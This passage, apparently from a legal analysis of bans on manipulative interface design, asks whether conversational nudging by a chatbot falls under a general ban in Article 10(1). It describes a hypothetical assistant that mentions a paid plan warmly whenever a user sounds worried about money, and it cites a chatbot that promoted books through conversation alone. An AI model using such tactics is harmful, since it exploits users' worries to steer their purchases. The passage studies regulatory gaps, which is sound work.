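The largest gap concerns conversation, because the known entries mostly describe buttons, boxes and notifications. The assistant could influence Ana without any of these, for example by mentioning the paid plan warmly whenever she sounded worried about money. Salvi and colleagues' chatbot promoted books very effectively through conversation alone. An authority would have to challenge such tactics under the general ban in Article 10(1), which would apply only if a court accepted that a chatbot's sentences are part of an interface. The authority would again have to show that the sentences were likely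 to manipulate people or distort their decisions. The Commission could add conversational tactics to the list later, but it would have to describe them precisely enough to exclude honest advice.
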